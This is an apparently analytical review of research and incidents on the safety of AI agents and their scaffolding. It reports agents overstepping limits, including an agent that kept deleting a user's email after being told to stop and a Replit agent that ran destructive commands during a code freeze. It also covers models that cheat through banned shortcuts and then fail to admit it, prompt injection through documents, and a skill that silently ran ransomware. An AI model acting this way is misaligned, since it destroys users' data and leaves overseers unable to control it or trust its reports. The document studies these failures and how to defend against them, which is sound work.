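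The result can't be credited to the safety rules alone, because the study never tested them apart from the other rules on the page. The page contains five safety rules, such as checking before deleting anything and treating text inside emails as information rather than orders, and five rules about doing the job well, such as processing every item and not just the first few. The second group makes an agent more active. Given without the guides, the same page raised the unsafe action rate to between 13% and 17% in all five pairings tested.

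The size of the improvement may not carry over to other work either. Li and colleagues wrote the rules after studying 1,200 runs of Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI, on 40 of the same 44 tasks. The unsafe action rate later fell furthest in that configuration. A company that writes rules after studying its own assistant's failures should expect a smaller benefit on new requests.

A sensible rule against obeying instructions found in documents can also lead an agent to ignore legitimate restrictions. In one task, a document included an instruction not to amend client contracts until the clients had been notified. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code noticed the instruction but dismissed it as document text that its rules said not to obey, and amended all five contracts. The rule was meant to protect the agent from strangers' instructions, but it doesn't distinguish those from instructions written by the company's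 lawyers. The engineers of the office assistant will have to deal with this too, because offices put many legitimate restrictions in emails.

### What a question cannot test

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gringras tested models on answering questions, which they could already do without a scaffold. A scaffold could make their answers better or worse, but the test gave them no way to take harmful actions such as deleting a file. Li and colleagues started with agents that could barely act, so their instructions made harm possible for the first time. Neither result shows that scaffolding changes a model's underlying tendencies. Together they suggest that an agent can go from harmless to harmful while its model's score on safety questions stays almost the same.

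Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why we should expect this gap. A test question is short, usually states the relevant facts, and often lists the possible actions. An agent reads a lot of material and has to work out which parts matter and what it could do about them. For example, a question might ask whether an assistant should send salary figures to an outsider, and almost any model will say no. The office assistant might come across the same request as the fourteenth message in a long thread, after its user has asked it to clear up whatever is outstanding. It would have to notice the problem before it could refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that it is still an open empirical question whether answers predict an agent's behaviour.

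A more direct test is to give a model the same request and the same rules with and without tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) did this with a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000. Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rules when it could only write text. With a payment tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests, 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment, and 12% of those that described an emergency. Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of text-only cases, depending on the type of request. With the tool, its rate ranged from 0% for plain requests to 76% for supposed internal adjustments.

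The comparison is imperfect because it counts bad advice in one condition and attempted payments in the other. Both models are also old, and moving money is only one kind of task. But unlike Gringras's experiment, this one kept the rules and requests the same while giving the model the power to act on them, and Llama 3.1's clean record in conversation poorly predicted what it did with that power.

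Yu and colleagues also compared what the models attempted with what they achieved. On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the bank's software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases when the software allowed them. An agent whose permissions stop every bad payment may be safe enough to use, but counting only completed payments does not show how often it relies on those permissions. The office assistant's engineers should therefore count blocked actions too, to see what would happen if somebody relaxed the permissions.

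### Harmful requests early and late in a session

Most safety tests present a harmful request at the start of a fresh session, but real assistants may receive one after a morning of ordinary work. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) found that all seven open-weight models it tested were safer after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start, by 9 to 52 points. The models received 400 harmful requests, each after between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks that used the same tools. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the agent did harm or tried to. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

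| Share of harmful requests handled safely | At the start | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 39% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 46% | 53% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53% | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83% | 88% | 90% | 92% |

To find out why, Sun and colleagues altered parts of the earlier conversation. Adding the users' ordinary requests to an empty conversation improved safety by 17 points on average, while adding the agent's replies improved it by only 8. When they kept the requests and replaced the replies with unrelated text, Llama 3.1 8B handled 92% of the harmful requests safely, far more than after genuine work. They suggest that a series of ordinary tasks makes the model act more like a responsible agent. A simpler explanation, that a harmful request stands out more after several normal ones, can't fully account for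 the improvement, because most of the models also improved after a conversation made up entirely of unrelated text.

Sun and colleagues recommend that agents complete five to ten ordinary tasks before they receive any risky request. Genuine tasks did not make the agents worse at their work, although fake replies did. A routine orchestration choice can therefore affect the office assistant's safety. If the software opens a new session for every request, the model is always at the start of a session, where these models were least safe.

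I'd be cautious about relying on the effect. The study did not include any leading commercial model, and the safest model it tested gained the least. The harmful requests came openly from the user, so the results provide little evidence about honest mistakes or instructions hidden in an email. The longest sessions had 20 earlier tasks, and in much longer ones the scaffolding may start to shorten the record and drop safety instructions. A tester can avoid having to choose a single starting point by presenting the same harmful request both at the beginning of a session and after some work.

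### How much depends on the model

The model still matters. In OpenClaw, with the same guides and rules, the unsafe action rate was 23% for Flash-Lite and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models come from Google, so knowing a model's developer may not help much in predicting how safely it will act, although the gap could be due to chance.

Models also differ in how often they cheat. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counted an action as cheating if it was banned or outside the task's scope and the model used it as a shortcut to the goal. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates across 475 runs per model included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These were all cybersecurity tasks, so the rates may differ for office work. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety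 institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's view that training methods substantially shape this behaviour, "and not just raw capability". If so, a buyer can't assume that a more capable model will cheat either less or more.

Some of a model's behaviour carries over from one scaffold to another. With both guides and rules, Opus 4.6 had an unsafe action rate of 23% in both OpenClaw and Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.6 had 13% in both. The rates for GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 changed by no more than 3 points. Flash-Lite's rate, however, was 23% in OpenClaw and 33% in Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues attribute that gap to permissions, since OpenClaw blocks commands by default and Gemini CLI allows them. In *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attack success rates varied less across three scaffolds with one model (40.0% to 48.6%) than across five models in one scaffold (40% to 75%).

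So the company can reasonably use published safety results to reject a model. A model that fell for three-quarters of the attacks in somebody else's tests is a poor candidate for an assistant with access to everyone's mail, and a few weeks of work on the scaffolding is unlikely to fix it. A good result is harder to use, because a model that handles one danger well can handle another badly. In Li and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 never obeyed the instruction planted in one shared document, whichever scaffold it ran in, but it made forbidden amendments in 9 of 20 runs on the contracts task.

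Asking the agent whether it behaved well can't replace testing it. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. The company would do better to use Li and colleagues' method, running the assistant on a duplicate mailbox and calendar and then comparing them with the originals. If the assistant has sent Dana's salary to a stranger, the comparison will show it, even if the assistant doesn't report it.

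## What goes wrong in the scaffolding of agents already in use?

Testing the office assistant on a duplicate mailbox helps only if the duplicate resembles the real one in the ways that matter. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, ran an agent in the OpenClaw scaffold on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox, and it began deleting her email.

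### The deleted email

Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduces Yue's account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". But her real inbox was so large that the scaffolding had to compress the record of the task, which is known as compaction. Yue says her instruction was lost during compaction.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands in a terminal. In one comment, it described its plan as a "nuclear option" that would trash everything from before 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it to stop three times in the next three minutes, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

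Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The plan in the screenshot excluded recent mail and the keep list, so the agent may not have deleted the entire inbox.

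If Yue is right about the cause, the compaction failed by dropping her rule. Many scaffolds have the model write the summary, and if this one did, the model was partly at fault too. The loss mattered so much only because the rule was given to the model as text and not enforced by the permissions, which let the agent delete mail without her approval. If the permissions had required her consent for every deletion, the agent could have lost the rule and done no harm.

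It is harder to say why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. The scaffolding may have held her messages until the agent finished what it was doing, which would be a fault in a connection. Or the model may have read them and continued anyway, which would be a fault in the model. The screenshot is consistent with both explanations. A more careful model might also have asked before deleting so much mail, even without the instruction.

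Compaction may not be the whole explanation either. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed some, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

The weeks of success on the test inbox were evidence only about short records, because the small inbox never triggered compaction. Similarly, Ariane 4's trajectory never pushed the horizontal velocity value past its limit. The office assistant's engineers could test for this fault by giving it a rule at the start of a task and then enough mail to force at least one compaction.

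### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had far more tests and users than Yue did, but it still released three harmful changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. Users complained for weeks that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to the company's scaffolding. The changes also affected two related products, but not the API, which other developers use to connect the same models to their own software.

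| In force | Change | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

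Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic found in its own tests that at medium effort the model was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so it made medium the default and told users why. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic eventually decided this was the wrong trade-off.

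The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the record so the model can see at each step why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic's servers cache recently processed prompts, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, the cached copy is gone and the servers have to process the whole record again. Anthropic therefore decided to clear old reasoning from the record once, when the user came back.

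Once triggered, a bug in Claude Code made every request for the rest of the session instruct the API to keep only the latest block of the model's reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind that step disappeared. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had done what it did. The repeated clearing also kept later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

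Anthropic locates this fault in the connection between Claude Code's handling of the record, the API and the model's extended reasoning. Integration readiness level 4 requires a check that the data received is the data sent. That check would have found nothing wrong, because the scaffolding asked for the deletion and the API carried it out. To catch the fault, engineers would have had to check whether the model still had the information it needed to continue the task.

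The third change added two sentences to the system prompt, the developers' standing instructions. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the new prompt for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations it ran. During the later investigation, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. On one of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower because of the new instruction.

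That figure applies to one evaluation, not to coding in general. Anyone who runs enough evaluations will find one where the score drops by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. A loss this small is also hard to detect without many tasks.

The models played some part. Anthropic made the first change because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for too long, and the third because Opus 4.7 wrote too much. It adjusts Claude Code to suit each new model before release. A company that adopts a better model may therefore also get new scaffolding, which will have had much less use.

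### Why it looked like a general decline

The dates in the table explain part of the confusion. For the first three weeks, only the lower effort was in force. The bug then overlapped with it for 12 days and continued alone for three more. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes should have affected anyone who had installed the latest update. The new instruction then took effect.

What users noticed also depended on their settings and habits. Someone who had set the effort to high and always started fresh sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April, while a user who left sessions open overnight might have found Claude Code careless in early March and forgetful a few weeks later. Their combined complaints about "Claude" made it look as if the model was getting worse in an inconsistent way. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports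 from normal variation in user feedback.

Anthropic's tests showed that Claude Code was less intelligent at medium effort, but the company released the change to medium effort anyway because it considered the loss acceptable. This failure was one of judgement, and more testing of the same kind might not have prevented it. It was the first of the three problems covered in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, which concludes, not quite accurately, that the company's evaluations and internal use failed to catch any of them.

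The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

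These idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", were common for some users. In a post of the same title (2026), Willison counted 11 open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A test suite that starts every session fresh would miss most of how a user like him works. The staff who use the office assistant will probably also leave conversations open during lunch or meetings.

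Outside evidence supports part of Anthropic's account. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This kind of audit can reveal a change in how an agent works even when the agent still completes most of its tasks. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

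Other complaints remain unsettled, and InfoQ repeats them without testing them. One commenter suspected that Anthropic had trimmed idle sessions to cut its own costs. A user claimed that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Another complained that Claude Code handed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that only detailed logs showed this. Anthropic's report is the company's own account of its mistakes, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its models were sound. But the report is unusually specific about dates and causes, and much of it is unflattering.

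### Other incidents and how common they are

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit reportedly ran unauthorised destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Production data was lost. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as one of the serious consequences of unreliable agents.

If the agent knew about the freeze, the model was at fault for choosing to run the commands. The permissions were also at fault, because they let the agent run destructive commands on live data. As in Yue's case, a connection was missing, because declaring the freeze did not change what the agent could do. A better model might have respected the freeze, but permissions that enforced it would have protected the data from any model.

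These cases show how scaffolding can fail, but not how often. Xiong and colleagues report that OpenClaw had 3.2 million monthly active users within five months of its release. If one user in 10,000 lost mail this way each month, there would be 320 cases a month, and if one in a million did, there would be about three. A single famous case is compatible with either rate, and nobody has published how many people give such agents permission to delete mail.

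Which incidents become known also depends on who is involved. Yue's story spread partly because a safety specialist at a large technology company had lost control of an agent. Even so, the AI Incident Database did not add an entry until almost four months later, and the entry lists only one press report. The Claude Code problems became known because many people used the product and sent feedback. If the office assistant became slightly forgetful, its few hundred users might complain for months without any database recording it.

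### What developers test

Studies of code avoid part of this problem, because researchers can examine agents that nobody selected for having failed. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them. Their count of tests included only Python functions whose names began with "test_", in files whose names began the same way. They found about 16,000 tests in the frameworks and 111,000 in the applications, then recorded what each test in a random sample checked.

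| What the test checks | Frameworks (377 tests) | Applications (382 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, data processing and similar resources | 112 | 149 |
| The model's planning and reasoning | 18 | 19 |
| Prompts | About 1% | About 1% |

Developers mostly test the parts that behave the same way every time. This is sensible up to a point, since a calendar search has a right answer and costs almost nothing to test, while testing a prompt means calling a model repeatedly and judging answers that vary. Only 1.1% of the application tests, and none of the framework tests, used DeepEval, a tool that has another model grade the output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that general-purpose test tools have no built-in way to check a sequence of tool calls or its side effects.

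The low figure for prompts looks more concerning given the Claude Code case, in which two sentences were enough to lower the quality of the work. But the figure is imprecise because it represents only about four tests in each sample. Some developers may also evaluate their prompts in ways that this definition of a test excludes.

The sample of applications has two further weaknesses. Hasan and colleagues found 1,144 active projects but dropped 705 of them for having fewer than two test files. Some of those may have had test files with other names, but many probably had hardly any tests, so the study describes the better-tested part of the field. The ten largest test collections also contained about 70% of all application tests. Because the researchers sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests, the results mostly reflect how those ten projects were tested.

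Xiong and colleagues studied how thoroughly developers test the scaffolding of ten popular open-source agents. They traced which lines of the scaffolding depend on the model's output, such as those that handle its tool requests, and measured how many of these lines the developers' tests ran. They also inserted small faults into this code and counted how many made at least one test fail.

| Agent | Model-dependent lines that tests run | Inserted faults that tests catch |
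|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 42% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 24% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 4% |
| *Average of all ten* | 44% | 34% |

The second column matters more, because a test can run a line without checking that it does the right thing. On average, the tests missed two-thirds of the inserted faults. Kimi Code's tests caught 71%, which shows that the neglect is avoidable. Its developers had built reusable tools that imitate the model's responses, including whole sequences of them, which made it easier to test many situations. All ten projects are agents, so the figures can't show whether agents are tested less thoroughly than other software.

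A version of OpenClaw from about a month after Yue lost her emails did better than average. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it would handle a crowded inbox safely. The tests may never combine a long record, a rule from the user and a compaction, even if they run each relevant line of code separately.

The gaps in testing are largest in the parts of the scaffolding that are hardest to simulate. Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 points where the code makes a decision based on the model's output. The tests tried every outcome at 26% of these points and did not reach half of them at all. They tried every outcome for 38% of the decisions about tool use, but for only 18% of those about error recovery and 14% of those about orchestration. The office assistant's newest code is its orchestration and memory store, so its engineers will have the same difficulty testing it.

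The researchers also built a program that writes tests for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper appeared. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs in the agents, while the best rival program detected 2. Even with many automatically generated tests, a team should expect most of its bugs to remain.

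### Safeguards that cover only one route

An agent often has several ways of doing the same thing. If the office assistant needs approval to send an invitation through the calendar, it may still be able to email the same invitation as an attachment without asking. Yue's agent deleted mail by running terminal commands, so a confirmation step in an email program would not necessarily have stopped it.

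*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agents for scaffolding problems. In 152 of them, the agent could do similar things in more than one way, so a control on one might not cover another. Of those 152 projects, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, 106 had a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what the agent can affect), and 101 had permission rules. Tests for hostile input, or for failures that develop over several tool calls, were rare.

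The 152 projects are structured in a way that could let someone bypass a safeguard, but Dai and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could. They also recorded which mechanisms were in the code without trying them out, so an approval step they recorded may not work. The study is most useful as a reason for the office assistant's engineers to list every route by which the assistant can send, share or delete something, and then test the same forbidden action on each route.

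Agents built from several frameworks may have more connections to check. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), 96% of the most popular projects examined combine more than one framework.

Commercial products may be better tested than any of this code. Their developers can afford larger test teams, and they may keep their best tests private. The Claude Code case suggests that this helps less than a buyer might hope, but it is one case. The office assistant's scaffolding is nominally commercial too, but a small team wrote it in a few weeks, so the open-source projects may be a fairer comparison for it than Claude Code.

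### Skills from strangers

Companies also add scaffolding that other people wrote, such as skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. The office assistant's engineers might install a skill that formats meeting notes, and any scripts in it would run with the assistant's permissions.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills. Neither marketplace required a security review. The researchers removed duplicates, very short skills, those not in English, and those whose source had disappeared, then scanned the remaining 31,132 with software that combines fixed rules about suspicious code with a language model that classifies the instructions. The software flagged 26.1% as having at least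 one vulnerability.

The word covers malicious code, careless code, and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it, such as asking for access to more files than necessary. Skills with patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent made up 5.2%. Among skills for security work the rate was 67.4%, but a tool for testing defences has to do many things that look like an attack. So the study does not show that a quarter of all skills are dangerous to install, though even 5.2% would be about 1,600 packages.

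The scanner's errors probably don't change the total much. When Liu and colleagues compared its results with 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, 86.7% of its alarms were correct and it found 82.5% of the real vulnerabilities. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the corrected share is

$$26.1\% \times \frac{0.867}{0.825} \approx 27.4\%$$

The false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. A larger uncertainty comes from the 7,353 skills the researchers excluded because their source had been deleted. Malicious skills are more likely to disappear after being noticed, so the original share may have been higher. The figure also counts every skill equally, however many people use it, so it is not the chance that a typical installed skill is vulnerable.

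User approval is a weak safeguard against a harmful skill, because once approved, the skill can read files, download code and open network connections without further approval. Liu and colleagues describe a demonstration by security researchers at Cato CTRL in which a skill advertised as a tool for making animated images could silently download and run ransomware. The model may work perfectly during such an attack, because the harm comes from code supplied to it as a trusted tool.

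Even a careful review of a skill covers only the version reviewed. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) points out that earlier studies treat skills as fixed, although their developers keep changing them. The office assistant's engineers can read a meeting-notes skill line by line before installing it, but they also need to stop it from updating automatically afterwards.

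## Can an agent be given a maturity level that assessors agree on?

The office assistant's engineers could spend months checking for every fault found in other people's scaffolding. A company comparing several finished agents has even less time, and would like someone else to check each one and report a single maturity level. These levels would help only if different assessors gave the same agent the same level and agents with higher levels failed less often. Researchers have begun to measure whether assessors agree, but they know very little about whether the levels predict failures.

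### Scales for machine learning

*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts NASA's scale to software that learns from data, with levels from 0 (theory) to 9 (deployment with monitoring). A technology moves up a level only after a review. Fellow researchers do the review at level 1, engineers join at level 3, and the level 6 review has to cover legal compliance. At level 8, a panel representing everyone with a stake in the product goes through each requirement and the evidence for it.

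A record called a TRL Card follows the technology from level to level. It lists data sources, versions and assumptions, so the people who deploy a model can see what the people who trained it assumed. The Ariane 5 inquiry board similarly asked for all restrictions on a unit's use to be put in writing.

Work can also move down the scale, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. Reviewers at level 5 may find a problem and send the work back to level 4. Other switchbacks are planned from the start, such as one from level 4 to level 2 for further research.

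In one of their examples, a team building a phone app that sorts rubbish for recycling used an off-the-shelf vision model and an existing data pipeline, so it skipped levels 0, 1 and 3 and began at level 4. Many difficulties then arose from combining parts that other people had developed and validated separately. The scale works sensibly here because a system takes the level of its least mature part, and the new parts still have to go through the reviews.

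The scale works less well when the fault is in the model. Lavin and colleagues warn that a team that starts at level 4 may not be equipped to return to research it never did. The office assistant's company can't redo the research behind its model, so if the model misinterprets what the memory store returns, the company can only change the scaffolding or choose another model. The level definitions also don't cover tool permissions or a person's approval of individual actions, which matter a great deal in an agent. The evidence for the scale comes from projects its developers worked on, which show that teams can use it but not that it improved their results.

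Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, combined this scale with two others to make the Unified AI Readiness Level. Its nine levels depend mainly on where a system has worked, from sample data up to monitored daily operation. Six further dimensions can hold the level down: how clearly the team has defined the task, whether the data exist, their quality, the legality of using them, the expert knowledge available, and the choice and testing of the learning method. The final level is

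$$L = \min(\ell, c_1, \ldots, c_6, \rho)$$

Here $\ell$ is the level the working environment supports. Each cap $c_i$ is 9 if there is no known problem and 6 or 4 if there is, depending on its severity. The last term, $\rho$, is 7 for a system in a regulated field without certification and 9 otherwise. A successful pilot that uses data of doubtful legality therefore can't get above level 4.

Under the rules, a system does not inherit the maturity of a pretrained model inside it, so the office assistant would need its own rating. But a cap applies only if the system's description reveals a problem. Missing information counts as neutral, so a company's failure to say whether the memory store mixes up employees would not lower the assistant's level. The dimensions also mostly concern the data and methods behind a learned model, and none covers permissions or orchestration.

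Vasquez and colleagues automated the scale with a panel of language model judges. One judge places the work on the scale, six others each look for problems in one dimension, and ordinary code takes the minimum. A final judge can lower the result but not raise it. They tested this on ten master's and doctoral theses, using one model, Qwen3 32B, and compared it with simpler methods that put all the rules into a single prompt.

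| Rules given to the model | Average level of the ten theses |
|---|---|
| Original TRL scale, one prompt | 4.7 |
| European adaptation of the TRL scale for AI, one prompt | 6.2 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level, one prompt | 4.7 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level, panel of judges | 4.5 |

The panel noticed at least one problem that the single prompt had missed. In a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the judge for data quality found a statement that the validation data were unbalanced, which lowered the level from 5 to 4. The European adaptation gave much higher levels. It put one thesis at level 7, a prototype in real operation, because the program had reconstructed a single object with a real camera.

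No experts had rated the theses, so the test can't show which levels were right, and the panel's lower average may be too low. It does show how much the rules matter, since the same model's average for the same ten theses changed by 1.7 levels. Vasquez and colleagues also cite an earlier language model assistant that assigned ordinary TRLs to eight prototypes. It matched the experts on four and came within one level on three more. That is encouraging, but eight prototypes is a very small sample, and neither test involved judging an agent's scaffolding.

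### How AgentStripes assigns a level

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) gives one released version of an agent a level from 0 to 7, called stripes, according to how well its developers have built and demonstrated the mechanisms that keep it reliable and safe. The scale does not measure the ability of the underlying model. For an agent with a proven model and new scaffolding, it therefore covers the scaffolding, the part that most needs examining, but a high level wouldn't show that the agent does its job well.

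Assessors rate 40 capabilities from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). One is that a run cannot continue indefinitely, and another is that actions with real effects either wait for a person's approval or can't do serious harm. Assessors separately record the strength of the evidence for each rating, which the scale converts into a credit.

| Where the evidence comes from | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
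| Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own tests, or independent tests | 1.00 |

Rating a mechanism's quality separately from the evidence for it improves on a plain technology readiness level (TRL). The evidence that the office assistant asks before sending an invitation might be a statement in its manual, an approval step in its code, or a tester's observation. A buyer should trust these to different degrees, even if the mechanism would be equally good in each case.

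The scale then combines ratings and credits into a score out of 100:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\sum_i w_i \,\frac{r_i}{3}\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating of capability $i$, $e_i$ is its evidence credit, and $w_i$ is 3, 2 or 1 depending on how much harm a weakness could cause. Every 12.5 points adds one level. Like the SRL, this formula does arithmetic on ordinal ratings, and it can produce odd results. For example, a strong approval step that exists only in the manual contributes $1 \times 0.50 = 0.50$, more than an adequate one in the code, which contributes $0.67 \times 0.70 \approx 0.47$.

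Failing a gate can keep an agent at a low maturity level however well it does elsewhere, so the score matters less than it seems to.

| Level | What the gates require, besides the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A documented purpose, instructions for running the agent, described tools, and no exposed passwords or keys |
| 2 | At least a 2 on every safety capability |
| 3 and 4 | Safety behaviours shown in the developer's runs |
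| 5 and 6 | Safety behaviours shown in a suite anyone can rerun, or in the assessor's tests |
| 7 | Safety behaviours shown in tests independent of both developer and assessor |

Six capabilities count as safety capabilities: limiting every run, reporting failures, separating untrusted text from instructions, controlling consequential actions, protecting secrets, and isolating any code the agent runs. An agent that scores 1 on any of them stays at level 1, whatever its other scores. An assistant that could delete mail without asking, as Summer Yue's did, would normally be rated level 1.

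To get past level 2, an agent has to show the safety behaviours in actual runs. Testers run every scenario at least five times, and the agent has to succeed every time. They plant hidden instructions in at least 20 cases that the developers have not seen, and none may trigger a consequential action. They also cause at least ten tool failures, and each time the agent has to tell its user or the calling program what it did and did not do. For the office assistant, testers would have to try every tool that can send or delete something, including when an email contains instructions to misuse that tool.

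However, the gates don't cover some of the assistant's worst weaknesses. Keeping each user's memory separate is one of the 40 capabilities, but it has only a medium weight. If the memory store failed at this completely, the assistant would lose less than 4 of 100 points in a full assessment, which is under a third of a level. An emergency stop counts only when it raises the score, so an agent without one loses nothing. Keeping the model's context within limits earns credit, but no capability specifically covers whether the user's instructions survive when the scaffolding shortens the record.

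### Thirty public agents

Naik and colleagues applied the scale to 30 public agents on GitHub, written mainly in Python. Three language model judges, nearly always Claude Sonnet 5.5, rated each agent from up to 90,000 characters of its code and documentation. The judges had no evidence from running the agents, so no agent could be rated above level 2.

| Result | Agents |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 17 |
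| Level 2 | 1 |
| Undecided between 0 and 1 | 9 |
| Undecided between 1 and 2 | 3 |

The 12 undecided results are not evidence that those agents are poor, because whenever the judges could not rate a gate capability, the material they needed was in the release but not in the dossier. Half of the agents had more than 130 text files in the folder under assessment, but the judges typically saw 11. In one case, the judges could see time limits on individual commands, but not the file containing the main loop's step limit. In three others, the dossier cut off the introductory file before the instructions for running the agent.

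The most common definite shortfalls were a failure to isolate generated code (16 agents) and weak control over consequential actions (15). Of the seven releases that were frameworks for building agents, six failed the safety gate, three of them only because a safeguard was off by default. LangGraph, for example, offers an approval step and Agno offers a step limit, but a developer has to turn them on. If the office assistant's engineers used such a framework, some of its safeguards may never have been active.

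The levels depend heavily on where Naik and colleagues set the gates. They varied the credits, weights and several other settings at random 2,000 times, and this never changed the level of more than one agent. But lowering the safety requirement from a rating of 2 to 1 would have changed the levels of 13 of the 30 agents. They set this requirement by their own judgement and have not checked it against any record of harm. They also revised the rules after seeing results from the same agents. Under the earlier rules, 26 agents were at level 1, four were at level 2, and none was undecided.

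### Same evidence, different evidence

To find out whether the levels were repeatable, Naik and colleagues compared the results of different panels of judges. They counted an undecided agent at the lower of its two possible levels. The raw share of matching levels can mislead, because two panels that use only a few levels will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

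Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What changed | Matching levels | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges, with the same dossier | 27 of 30 | 0.79 | 0.52 to 1.00 |
| The judges and, for most agents, the dossier | 11 of 22 | 0.09 | −0.24 to 0.42 |

A new panel given the same dossier nearly always assigned the same maturity level. When both the panel and the dossier changed, the panels agreed on half of the agents, compared with about 45% expected by chance. The new judges probably weren't the main cause of the disagreement, since in another comparison a new panel given the same dossiers for eight agents matched every level.

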